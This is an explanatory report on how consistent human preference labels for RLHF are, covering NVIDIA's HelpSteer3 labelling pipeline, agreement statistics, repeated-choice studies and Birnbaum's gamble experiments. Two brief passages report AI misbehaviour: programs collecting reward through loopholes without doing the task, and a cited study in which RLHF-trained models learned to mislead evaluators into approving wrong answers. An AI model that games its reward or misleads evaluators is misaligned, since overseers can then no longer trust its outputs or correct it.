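# How consistent human preference judgments are, and how raters' education and expertise affect them

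## How preference labels are collected and what consistency means

A preference label is a person's recorded judgment of which of two answers from a language model is better. Developers use large collections of these labels to train chatbots. They first train a second model, the reward model, on the labels so that it can score any answer, and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The person who gives the labels is the rater, though many papers write "annotator" or "labeler".

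In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, and somebody has to write the rule that assigns the reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) grew out of the difficulty of writing that rule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) discusses what such a rule would look like for a household robot, and describes programs that collected reward through loopholes without doing the task. If people compare two attempts instead, nobody has to write the rule. Researchers tried this on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and in 2022 OpenAI applied it to general instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to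 those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Human judgment replaces a reward that nobody could write down, so the trained model depends on how stable that judgment is. It would be useful to know whether education or expertise makes it more stable.

### One label from start to finish

Companies rarely publish how they collect preference labels. NVIDIA is a partial exception. Its HelpSteer series is the largest recent release of human preference data, according to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest set, which has 40,476 labelled comparisons, and reprints the instructions given to raters.

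In one example from those instructions, a user asks who won Euro 2024, the men's European football championship. Spain won it on 14 July in Berlin. Response 1 correctly names Spain but gives the date as 13 July and the city as Munich. Response 2 gives the correct date and city but names England as the winner. Raters should rank Response 1 first despite its two errors, because Response 2's single error is about what the user asked. The ranking is relative, so the response ranked first can still be a bad answer.

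For the real comparisons, the NVIDIA team took prompts from public collections of chatbot conversations and had two different models from a pool of 17 respond to each prompt. Three to five raters judged each pair independently. Each rater chose one of six grades, from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better), with no grade for a tie, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. Raters could also declare both responses invalid. They could use a search engine but not a language model. Raters were instructed to prioritize overall helpfulness, then correctness, then clarity, and to consider length only when the responses were otherwise equal.

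The team removed a good deal of disagreement between raters before any training started. Suppose four raters gave the Euro 2024 pair −3, −2, −2 and +1. The team would keep the three labels closest to one another, dropping the +1, and average them to −2.33, which rounds to −2 and means Response 1 is better. If the three closest labels were still more than two points apart, the team discarded the comparison as too subjective or too carelessly judged. It also discarded any comparison that even one rater marked "neither is valid". Pairs whose average rounded to zero stayed in the published dataset but were left out of the reward model's training data.

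The reward model began as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, to which the team added a layer that turns a response into a single number. The link between such numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If the Spain answer scores 1.5 and the England answer 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same result, because the formula depends only on the difference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents the formula as an approximation of human preferences that often works well in practice.

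Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. In the standard version, the penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Here, a label in favour of Spain has a penalty of 0.31, and the training step widens the gap between the scores a little. A label in favour of England has a penalty of 1.31, and the step pushes the scores the other way about 2.7 times as hard. Surprising labels therefore change the model most, and some of them are slips, whose effect on reward models is discussed later. Wang and colleagues used a scaled variant of this penalty. According to *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF, most teams reduce graded labels to a plain winner and loser.

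The last step trains the language model itself. Wang and colleagues had it write four responses to each prompt, which the reward model then scored. The algorithm made a response more likely if it scored above the average of the other three and less likely otherwise, with a small penalty for departing from the original model. With a reward model trained on English-language labels, the language model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests, rose from 62.4 to 87.0. Raters take no part in this step. Ouyang and colleagues ran theirs on 31,000 prompts without human labels, so any tendencies the reward model had learned from the raters affected how it scored responses they had never seen.

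### Who the raters are

The first general-purpose preference datasets came from crowdworkers and volunteers, and Wang and colleagues attribute part of the datasets' low quality to limited quality control. Ouyang and colleagues instead used a screening test to choose a team of 40 contractors. They acknowledge that their model follows the preferences of a particular group, mostly those contractors and the researchers who instructed them, rather than any broader set of human values.

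Much preference labelling now goes through specialised vendors. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions contributed to HelpSteer3-Preference, and the entry requirements depended on the material. Raters needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for languages other than English. The requirements were lowest for general questions. These requirements do not by themselves show that a degree improved the labels.

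Vendors also test raters on the job. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two usual checks, agreement between raters on the same example and agreement between a rater and an expert. A rater could agree with other raters but not with the expert, or the reverse.

The vendor that collects the labels may influence them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, grades for the general, science and code comparisons, all from Scale AI, cluster around −2 and +2, while grades for comparisons in other languages, from a second vendor called Translated, cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trained its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger verdicts, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the two responses closer in quality.

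Preference labels are expensive to collect. Lambert says a small contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, and that much of the early data is thrown away.

### Where human labels still matter in 2026

Automatic checks and language models can now replace human raters for some tasks. For mathematics and much of programming, a computer can check the answer or run the code, and the result serves as the reward. For other tasks, a language model can act as judge. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, estimates that one human preference label costs $1 to $10 or more and an AI label less than a cent, and says that AI feedback has become the default.

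People still judge tasks that have no automatic check, such as deciding which of two stories is more engaging. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names pairwise preferences and rubrics (lists of criteria that a good answer should meet) as two dominant sources of training signal for such tasks. AI judges can do part of this work. Lambert reports that later papers, which tested models more broadly, found it best to send the hard comparisons to people and most of the others to AI, whereas early papers had claimed that AI feedback could replace human labels altogether. He says leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

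Human labels are also used to evaluate AI judges. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tests AI systems at choosing the better of two websites, scores each system by how often it agrees with the human choice. It runs every comparison twice with the sides swapped, because language models tend to favour one position. AI judges still need to be checked against human labels. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that their preferences differed substantially from people's, and that the differences changed with the data, so no fixed correction would remove them.

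It is unclear how much human labelling goes into the newest commercial models. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) states that most providers depend heavily on RLHF, which is in slight tension with Lambert's remark about AI feedback. Both could be true, since a company can run RLHF on a mix of human and AI labels, and Lambert says the mix is unknown.

He also repeats a rule of thumb from early debates on the subject, that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias. This rough rule relies on the distinction between noise and bias, which the word "consistent" tends to blur.

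### Four different properties

Repeat consistency means that a single rater makes the same choice when shown the same pair again, for example a week later.

Logical consistency concerns one person's preferences among several items. The best-known requirement is transitivity, which means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model assumes transitivity because it gives each item a single score. Lambert cites a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. They proved that a single numerical scale can represent a person's preferences if those preferences obey a few axioms, including transitivity. RLHF relies on this result, but Lambert thinks essentially none of the axioms hold for preference labels, since people's preferences change over time, depend on framing and can be intransitive when the options are complex.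 He draws on psychology and economics, which have mostly studied other kinds of choice, so his claim needs to be checked against actual preference labels.

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different people give the same item the same label. Accuracy is how closely a label matches the facts, or whatever standard the task sets.

Repeat consistency, transitivity and agreement between raters do not guarantee that labels are correct. Suppose a rater firmly believes that England won Euro 2024, when in fact Spain did, and does not check. She prefers the England answer to the Spain answer on Monday and again on Friday, so her repeat consistency is perfect. If a third response says that the tournament has not yet taken place, she prefers England to the third response, the third response to Spain, and England to Spain, so her choices are transitive. A colleague with the same false belief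 agrees with her on every pair. Their labels would still train a reward model to score a false answer above a true one.

In practice, training can produce answers that mislead people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that evaluators were more likely to approve wrong answers after the model had gone through RLHF.

For many comparisons, though, accuracy has no clear meaning. Lambert, for example, shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even among raters who understood the task in similar ways and were trying to be consistent, especially when the outputs were similar. Researchers cannot tell from a single label whether such disagreement comes from carelessness or a real difference in taste.

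The Bradley-Terry model does not separate these cases either. A probability of 0.73 could mean that 73% of people always choose A and 27% always choose B, or that every person chooses A 73% of the time. Only the raters in the first population have perfect repeat consistency, but the scores are the same for both. To tell the two apart, researchers have to show the same person the same pair more than once.

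### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two raters is the share of pairs on which they give the same label. Suppose it is 73%, close to the figure that *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives for raters comparing summaries. Part of that would happen by luck. If each rater picks the first response half the time, two people who never read the responses would both pick the first on 25% of pairs and both pick the second on another 25%, and so agree on half of them. Kappa corrects for this:

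kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree 73% of the time and would agree 50% of the time by chance, kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect, so these raters are a little under halfway between the two.

Chance agreement depends on how often raters choose each option. If two raters each pick the first response 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and a raw agreement of 73% would give a kappa of only 0.16. Raw agreement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often raters chose each option.

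On graded scales, researchers often measure agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a large disagreement, such as −3 against +3, as much worse than a small one, such as −1 against +1. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, but they calculated it after removing outlying labels and the comparisons with the widest disagreement. Agreement was presumably lower before those removals.

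Neither measure shows who is right. Suppose two raters judge pairs that have a definite correct answer, and they make their mistakes independently. If each is right 84% of the time, they will agree on about 73% of pairs, because both will be right on 70.6% and both wrong on 2.6%. They would agree just as often if each were wrong 84% of the time.

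## Whether one rater gives the same answer twice

A rater who chooses differently when shown the same two responses again may have changed her mind, or she may have misread a line or clicked the wrong button. Psychologists who study choices between gambles have a fairly simple way to estimate how often people make such mistakes, which only requires the same people to answer the same question twice.

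### Slips and real preferences

Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca (2018), in *TEMAP2.R*, describe the true-and-error model as a way to separate changes in what a person really prefers from random error. The simplest version assumes that each person really prefers one of two options and has the same probability, e, of picking the other by mistake each time she chooses.

In an experiment on training, Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025, *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*) gave one group of 402 people no training and had them make the same choice between two lotteries several times. The first lottery had 20 tickets, of which 18 paid £96, one paid £14 and one paid £12. The second had 17 tickets paying £96, one paying £90 and two paying £12. The first is better because, for any given amount, its chance of paying at least that much is never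 lower than the second's and is sometimes higher. Most people made the mistake of choosing the second.

The table shows how the 402 people chose on two occasions, with a different choice in between. Here p is the share of people who really prefer the worse lottery.

| Two choices | People | Probability in the model | Number the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, then worse | 219 | p(1 − e)² + (1 − p)e² | 218.8 |
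| Worse, then better | 47 | e(1 − e) | 47.5 |
| Better, then worse | 48 | e(1 − e) | 47.5 |
| Better, then better | 88 | (1 − p)(1 − e)² + pe² | 88.1 |

Suppose a person prefers the worse lottery with probability p, and each time she chooses, she slips and picks the one she doesn't want with probability e. She picks the worse lottery both times if she prefers it and never slips, which has probability p(1 − e)², or if she prefers the better one and slips both times, which has probability (1 − p)e². Her two answers differ only if she slips exactly once, which has probability 2e(1 − e) whichever lottery she prefers. The share of people who changed their answer is therefore enough to estimate e. It was 95 out of 402, or 23.6%, so e is 0.137. (The equation's other solution, 0.863, would mean people usually pick the lottery they don't want.) The other counts then give a p of 0.724.

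So about 72% of these people really preferred the worse lottery, although it received only 66% of the choices on each occasion. Slips move an observed percentage towards 50%, because more people choose against the majority preference by mistake than choose in line with it by mistake.

The model predicts that equal numbers of people will switch in each direction, and 47 switched one way and 48 the other. Estimates for the same group on a second pair of lotteries were nearly the same, with p at 0.738 and e at 0.127. The model assumes that people keep the same preference between the two occasions. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, assume this within a block of trials but let preferences change between blocks. Their version counts any change of mind within a block as a slip.

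Repeating a question is much less useful for detecting mistakes that people make every time. Of the 307 people who gave the same answer twice, 219 chose the worse lottery both times, and by the model's estimates 99% of those 219 really preferred it. Most of them would have given the same answer if asked again, as would the rater who firmly believes that England won Euro 2024.

Overall, 76% of the group repeated their choice, which is a kappa of 0.47. Birnbaum (2000), in *Decision Making in the Lab and on the Web*, reports a somewhat higher figure. He had 124 undergraduates make 20 choices between gambles on a web page, then immediately repeat the whole set. On average they gave the same answer to 16.4 of the 20, or 82%. If slips were equally likely on every choice, that would imply a slip rate of 10% per answer. But some of the choices were easy because the two gambles were identical except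 that one had a larger prize, and these presumably raised the average.

If two raters with identical preferences each slipped 13.7% of the time when labeling responses, they would agree on only 76% of pairs. But that slip rate comes from choices between gambles. A rater comparing two long responses has more to misread than someone comparing a few prizes, though a large difference in quality might make her choice easier. The gambling data don't show which effect is bigger.

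### Repeated ratings of chatbot answers

Developers could run the same test by showing raters some pairs twice. But people rarely rate the same output twice in the most widely used datasets, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They argue that many labels in RLHF data do not reflect real preferences. Their evidence comes from two datasets of scores out of 100. People rated chatbot responses in conversation for PRISM, and 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts for PluriHarms.

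Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in a rater's scores. By this definition, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent in PRISM and 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

They also calculated an inconsistency rate for each rater. The median was 36.7% in PluriHarms and 56.4% in PRISM, and they conclude that a typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar prompts she rated. This is hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 20%, but the PRISM median appears to come from a much larger set of pairs. An appendix repeats the PRISM analysis at the same similarity threshold with 43,933 pairs instead of 683, and 54.9% of those are inconsistent. The reported average gap of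 23.7 points probably comes from the larger set too. If four-fifths of the 683 pairs were less than 15 points apart, the rest would have to differ by almost 60 points on average to produce that gap.

The software compared prompts and ignored responses, so none of these rates measures repeat consistency. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater scored two different responses and may have been right to score them differently. The larger pool probably has the same problem. Its inconsistency rate stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are loosely similar or identical, as one would expect if the ratings differed mainly because the responses did.

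The best evidence in PRISM is a set of 44 cases in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. One person saw a user write "Hello" and the chatbot reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated an accurate explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 and later 15. The average gap across the 44 cases was 35 points, but Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases because they were inconsistent. They do not report how many identical items received similar scores both times, so we have no PRISM figure to compare with the 76% and 82% from the gambles.

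A score can also change without changing a preference label. If a rater gives every response 20 points more on Friday than she did on Monday, all her scores are inconsistent by the 15-point rule, but she would still put every pair in the same order. A five-point change in one score is consistent by that rule, but it can reverse the order of two close responses.

### The same request in different words

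Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of related prompts. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. In each of the other four, one prompt seemed clearly worse, for example because it asked for more graphic detail about cruelty to an animal.

The overall rate of 36% combines the two kinds of pair, and for four of the seven pairs a difference in scores was the correct response. By the definitions in the appendix, in 106 of the 240 ratings counted as inconsistent, the rater scored the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

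The three equivalent pairs are more informative. Among these, 71% of the ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. In the most extreme case, one rater scored the first version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the second version 0.

It is hard to say how much of this comes from wording. On the reactor prompts, 24% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the average score was 15 points higher for one version. Raters as a group reacted to something in the text, so the two requests may not have been quite equivalent. On a pair about finding weaknesses in software, almost as many raters (22%) gave widely different scores, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the differences cancelled out, as random slips would. On a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, only 5% of raters gave scores that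 far apart. Three pairs are too few to show which pattern is typical. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran their own small survey, in which two of 15 participants gave equivalent prompts scores at least 15 points apart.

### No opinion, or an opinion formed on the spot

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In a 1964 study that Ghafouri and colleagues cite, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave barely related answers when asked the same political question at different times. Such answers became known as non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and the distribution of answers changes sharply when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Well-informed people also give them to questions they have never considered. HelpSteer3-Preference's scale has no grade for a tie,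 so a rater with no opinion has few ways to say so.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. One PRISM rater gave 87 and later 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. She could have seen the answer as balanced the first time and evasive the second, and both views are reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that labels based on constructed preferences carry some information. If someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, she has a weak preference for A, and they think training on it can be defensible.

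They sorted the 44 PRISM cases as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | The Kanye West answer rated 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact (the rater seems confused or inattentive) | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | An answer about leaders of insurrections, rated 63 and 85 |

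These percentages depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. To classify each case, they considered its content and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. Because they had already used content to assign the categories, their finding that content strongly predicted the category is close to automatic. All 18 cases of greetings and similar small talk, for example, were classified as non-attitudes. The researchers acknowledge that others might classify borderline cases differently, and that someone with no opinion and someone with a very unstable one could produce identical scores.

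With only two answers per person, the lottery data cannot distinguish occasional slips from guessing, even with hundreds of people. The four counts are what one would expect if everyone had a preference and slipped 13.7% of the time. They are also what one would expect if nobody slipped but 47% of people guessed, 43% always chose the worse lottery, and 10% always chose the better one. Asking each person four times could separate these possibilities, because about 8% of people should choose each lottery twice if everyone slips occasionally, compared with about 18% if nearly half are guessing.

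Some indirect evidence points against guessing on that scale. People in another group of the same experiment could say they were indifferent, and only 17 of 401 did so when they first faced the choice. But people without an opinion often give one anyway, so this result does not rule out that much guessing.

A simpler explanation for the PRISM cases is that raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that it varies with wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain. This reply is weaker than it looks because the paper contains no analysis of attention checks, and attention could also vary with content. A rater who has seen many greetings may stop reading them, and her scores would then look exactly like those classified as non-attitudes.

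### What happens when the inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters in PluriHarms reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They used a different definition of inconsistency for this analysis. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, the researchers divided the variation in her scores within a theme by the variation across random sets of prompts she had rated. A ratio near 1 means that her scores were as scattered within a theme as they were in general. Most raters had ratios below 1.

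A high ratio can result from careful rating. A theme can contain both mild and severe prompts, and a rater who distinguishes carefully between them will have more varied scores than one who gives every prompt in the theme a 95. This analysis does not measure whether raters give the same answer twice, because nobody in it rated the same thing more than once.

More consistent raters, those with lower ratios, also judged prompts to be more harmful. The more consistent half of the group scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. Part of the correlation may come from the way they built the measure. A strict rater who scores nearly every dangerous prompt close to 100 has little room to vary within a dangerous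 theme, so she will tend to get a low ratio. The abstract also describes 13.2 points as the shift that filtering produces, but it is the gap between the two halves, and dropping one half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

The researchers simulated the verdicts by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking the majority view, counting a score above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from the full group, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They do not state the total behind the 18.6%. If the figure counts only the 17 reversals, the total would be about 91 prompts. If it counts all 28 reversals from both halves, the total would be about 150, and removing the inconsistent raters would have reversed only 11% of verdicts.

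There is no comparison with a random half of the raters, which would probably reverse a few close verdicts. Without knowing how many, it is hard to say what effect selecting for consistency had. Ghafouri and colleagues say it remains an open question whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model.

### Which raters are inconsistent

If inconsistent raters had something in common, developers could avoid hiring them. Ghafouri and colleagues tried to predict the ratio from each rater's age, sex, race, income, politics, religion, use of social media, experience of online abuse and several psychological measures, but almost none of these helped. They conclude that moderate or large effects are unlikely, though small ones remain possible.

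The coefficient for education was 0.008 with a standard error of 0.009, so the data are compatible with no effect. The estimate is in the direction of more educated raters being less consistent, but it is tiny compared with the typical ratio of around 0.87.

This is useful evidence about general education, but it covers only 97 people and measures how much scores varied within a theme. It doesn't show how consistent subject experts are when they judge answers in their own field. A chemist might rate chemistry answers very consistently even if chemists are no more consistent than anyone else when rating harm in general.

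The same analysis suggests that the topic matters more than the rater. Differences between themes account for about half of the variance that the predictors did not explain, and stable differences between raters account for about a tenth. Based on these figures, a developer would learn more by identifying the questions that produce erratic answers than by looking for erratic raters. Again, this applies to the ratio and might not hold for repeated labels.

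### Fatigue, mood and strain

The true-and-error model treats a slip as random. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that a rater's condition while she works, including her mood and attention, could bias her labels in a particular direction. They focus mainly on raters who work for long periods under stress or with distressing material. Such raters might start to favour responses that offer immediate emotional reassurance.

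They model this by letting the scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the rater's state. Suppose a rested rater scores a soothing answer half a point below a blunt but more accurate one, and so chooses the soothing answer 38% of the time. Under strain, she scores it one point above the blunt answer and chooses it 73% of the time. If 40% of labels come from raters under strain, the soothing answer wins 52% of comparisons. The reward model learns to score it slightly higher, although rested raters prefer the blunt one.

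Ordinary changes of mood should do less damage. If raters' moods vary independently and have no overall tendency, they add noise that shrinks as the number of labels grows. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that no amount of averaging will remove a persistent shift in one direction. Shared working conditions make the problem worse, because raters under the same pressure provide fewer independent judgments than there are raters. Checks based on agreement would not catch the problem, since these raters would agree with one another.

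Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their proposal as a hypothesis, with five predictions and a plan for a pilot study. They do not claim to have shown the effect in any deployed model. They note that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, with much less about people who rank chatbot responses. The same workers might rotate between the two jobs, which would connect that evidence to ranking. Datasets seldom record the details needed to test the hypothesis, such as how long a rater had been working and what she had just read.

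Repeated pairs would help to test whether strain changes a rater's preferences, provided that the repeats fall in different sessions and the conditions in each are recorded. A rater who sees a pair twice within an hour is probably in the same state both times and will look consistent even if strain has changed her preferences. The repeats should also swap the positions of the two responses, as Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues did with their lotteries, because otherwise a rater who always clicks on the left will appear perfectly consistent.

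Checking whether raters repeat their answers need not cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that 500 repeats would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling job. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. That is enough to notice many of the raters who are guessing, since they would give the same label on only about 10 of 20 repeats, but too few to rank careful raters. A rater who gives the same label 80% of the time in the long run could easily do so on anywhere from 12 to 19 of 20 repeats.

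## Stochastic dominance and why people violate it

Some inconsistency comes from slips, but people can also hold a stable preference that makes no sense. To show this, researchers need a choice whose right answer doesn't depend on taste. Gambles can provide one, unlike poems, because one gamble can be better than another for everyone who prefers more money to less.

The two lotteries that Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues used were like this. They are a version in pounds of a pair that the psychologist Michael Birnbaum designed in 1997. In the original, gamble G+ pays $12 with a 5% chance, $14 with a 5% chance and $96 with a 90% chance. Gamble G− pays $12 with a 10% chance, $90 with a 5% chance and $96 with an 85% chance. G− can look better at first, because two of its three prizes are large. The chances of winning at least a given amount show otherwise:

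| Chance of winning at least | G+ | G− |
|---|---|---|
| $12 | 100% | 100% |
| $14 | 95% | 90% |
| $90 | 90% | 90% |
| $96 | 90% | 85% |

G+ pays more than G− in two rows and the same in the other two. Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance, and a person who chooses G− violates it. People should choose G+ whether they hate risk or enjoy it. Choosing G− costs them only 40 cents on average, though, since G+ pays an average of $87.70 and G− pays $87.30.

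### Three principles and one root gamble

Birnbaum derives dominance from three simpler principles. The first is transitivity. Someone who violates it by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would presumably pay a little each time to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C, and could keep losing money this way indefinitely.

The second is outcome monotonicity, which means that raising one prize while keeping everything else the same makes a gamble better. The third is coalescing, which concerns how a gamble is described. Each branch of the description lists a prize and its chance. If two branches have the same prize, merging them and adding their chances should not affect anyone's choice, and neither should splitting one branch into two.

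Both gambles come from a single root gamble, which pays $12 with a 10% chance and $96 with a 90% chance:

1. Split the root's $12 branch into two branches of 5% each. By coalescing, the gamble is exactly as good as before.
2. Raise one of these $12 prizes to $14. The result is G+, and by monotonicity it is better than the root.
3. Go back to the root and split its $96 branch into one of 85% and one of 5%. By coalescing, this changes nothing.
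4. Lower the prize on the 5% branch from $96 to $90. The result is G−, and by monotonicity it is worse than the root.

G+ is better than the root, and the root is better than G−, so by transitivity G+ is better than G−. Anyone who really prefers G− must break at least one of the three principles.

### What people choose

Birnbaum published his prediction that people would prefer G− before anyone had tested it. He and a colleague then included four such pairs among more than 100 other choices. Birnbaum reports that about 70% of 100 undergraduates chose the dominated gamble. A second study, with 110 new students and five new pairs, found similar rates.

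People who were confused and guessed would choose the dominated gamble half the time, and earlier experiments by other researchers had never found a rate significantly above 50%. A rate of 70% suggests that something about the dominated gamble attracts people.

Birnbaum (2004), in *Tests of rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory*, looked for a way of presenting the gambles that would prevent the violations. A total of 3,440 people, some of them undergraduates and others recruited through links on the web, made 20 choices each in one of 12 conditions. They saw two pairs of this type in the original form and again in a split form. For the pair above, the split form was:

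| Chance | G+, split | G−, split |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | $96 | $96 |
| 5% | $96 | $90 |
| 5% | $14 | $12 |
| 5% | $12 | $12 |

These are the same two gambles, but now the lines match up and G+ is at least as good on every line. Averaged over the 12 conditions, people violated dominance in 64.3% of choices in the original form and 12.2% in the split form. On this pair, 1,924 people violated dominance only in the original form, and 130 only in the split form.

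Other changes to the display made little difference. Pie charts, which let people see that two thin slices add up to a thicker one, left the violation rate at about 65%. Listing the prizes on all 20 tickets in each lottery left it at about 60%, even though people could then compare the lotteries without arithmetic. They could cross out the tickets that appeared in both, leaving $96 and $14 in one lottery and $90 and $12 in the other.

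The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested in 1986 that such violations came from how the outcomes of gambles are labelled. Suppose each prize depends on the colour of a marble, and both gambles use the same three colours. People may cancel red against red and white against white, and then notice only that a blue marble pays $90 in one gamble and $14 in the other. Birnbaum tested this on 157 students by separately varying whether the colours matched and whether the gambles were shown in split form. In the original form, the violation rate was 74.6% with matching colours and 74.1% with different ones. In the split form, the rates were 14.6% and 16.6%.

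The amounts at stake do not seem to explain the results either. Three participants in each of these studies played one of their chosen gambles for real prizes of up to $110. In an earlier experiment, students with a 1 in 15 chance of playing for up to $220 violated dominance about as often as students who had no chance to win money.

### Which principle fails

The drop from 64% to 12% suggests that people violate coalescing. Most obey monotonicity when the branches line up, and the two forms differ only in how the branches are split.

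Intransitivity is an unlikely cause. In another experiment that Birnbaum describes, people saw 166 gambles one at a time and stated the highest price a buyer should pay for each. The median price was $30 for G+ and $60 for G−, which violates dominance even though a ranking by price is always transitive. In *Dominance and transitivity*, Birnbaum (2023) also tested transitivity directly, using gambles chosen because they had produced intransitive choices in earlier studies. After correcting for slips, he estimated that only about 3% of preferences were intransitive.

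This result would be hard to reconcile with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a single score. The same gamble seems to need one score when its branches are merged and another when they are split, even if each person's preferences are transitive. These experiments only used gambles, so they don't show whether a chatbot's answer would likewise gain from spreading one good point over three bullet points.

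### Theories that allow violations and theories that forbid them

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, people multiply how much they value each prize by its probability and add up the results. Two 5% chances of $12 add as much to the total as one 10% chance of $12, so people who follow the theory would violate stochastic dominance only by mistake.

In cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, people can distort probabilities, but the distortion applies to the chance of winning at least a given amount. A branch's weight is the difference between two of these distorted chances. Birnbaum's example is a gamble with two separate 10% chances of $100 and an 80% chance of $10. With typical parameter values, the two $100 branches have weights of 0.186 and 0.075. If they are merged into one 20% branch, its weight is their sum, 0.261.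 The weights add up this way with any parameter values, so the theory always satisfies coalescing and dominance.

Birnbaum's own theory, the transfer of attention exchange (TAX) model, weights each branch separately by raising its probability to the power 0.7. A 10% branch gets a weight of 0.20 and a 5% branch gets 0.12, so two 5% branches together have more weight than one 10% branch. The model then moves some weight from branches with higher prizes to branches with lower ones, much as a cautious person pays more attention to bad outcomes. Each branch loses a fixed fraction of its original weight to every branch with a lower prize, a quarter in a three-branch gamble and a fifth in a four-branch one. The value of the gamble is the weighted average of its prizes.

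For Birnbaum's pair, the model gives these values:

| Gamble | Weight on $12 and $14 | Weight on $90 and $96 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | 60% | 40% | $45.80 |
| G− | 37% | 63% | $63.10 |
| G+, split | 52% | 48% | $53.10 |
| G−, split | 52% | 48% | $51.40 |

The small prizes in G+ have a combined chance of only 10%, but they take up two of its three branches and receive 60% of the weight. G− has one branch with a small prize and two with large prizes. In the split form, corresponding branches have the same chances and therefore the same weights, so the gamble with the better prizes must be valued more highly.

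In one display, Birnbaum listed all 20 tickets with no more than ten on a line, which split the large $96 branch of each gamble in two. If people treat each line as a branch, the model predicts that G−'s advantage will shrink from $17.30 to $4.50. The violation rate in this display was 53%, the lowest of the 12 conditions but still significantly above half.

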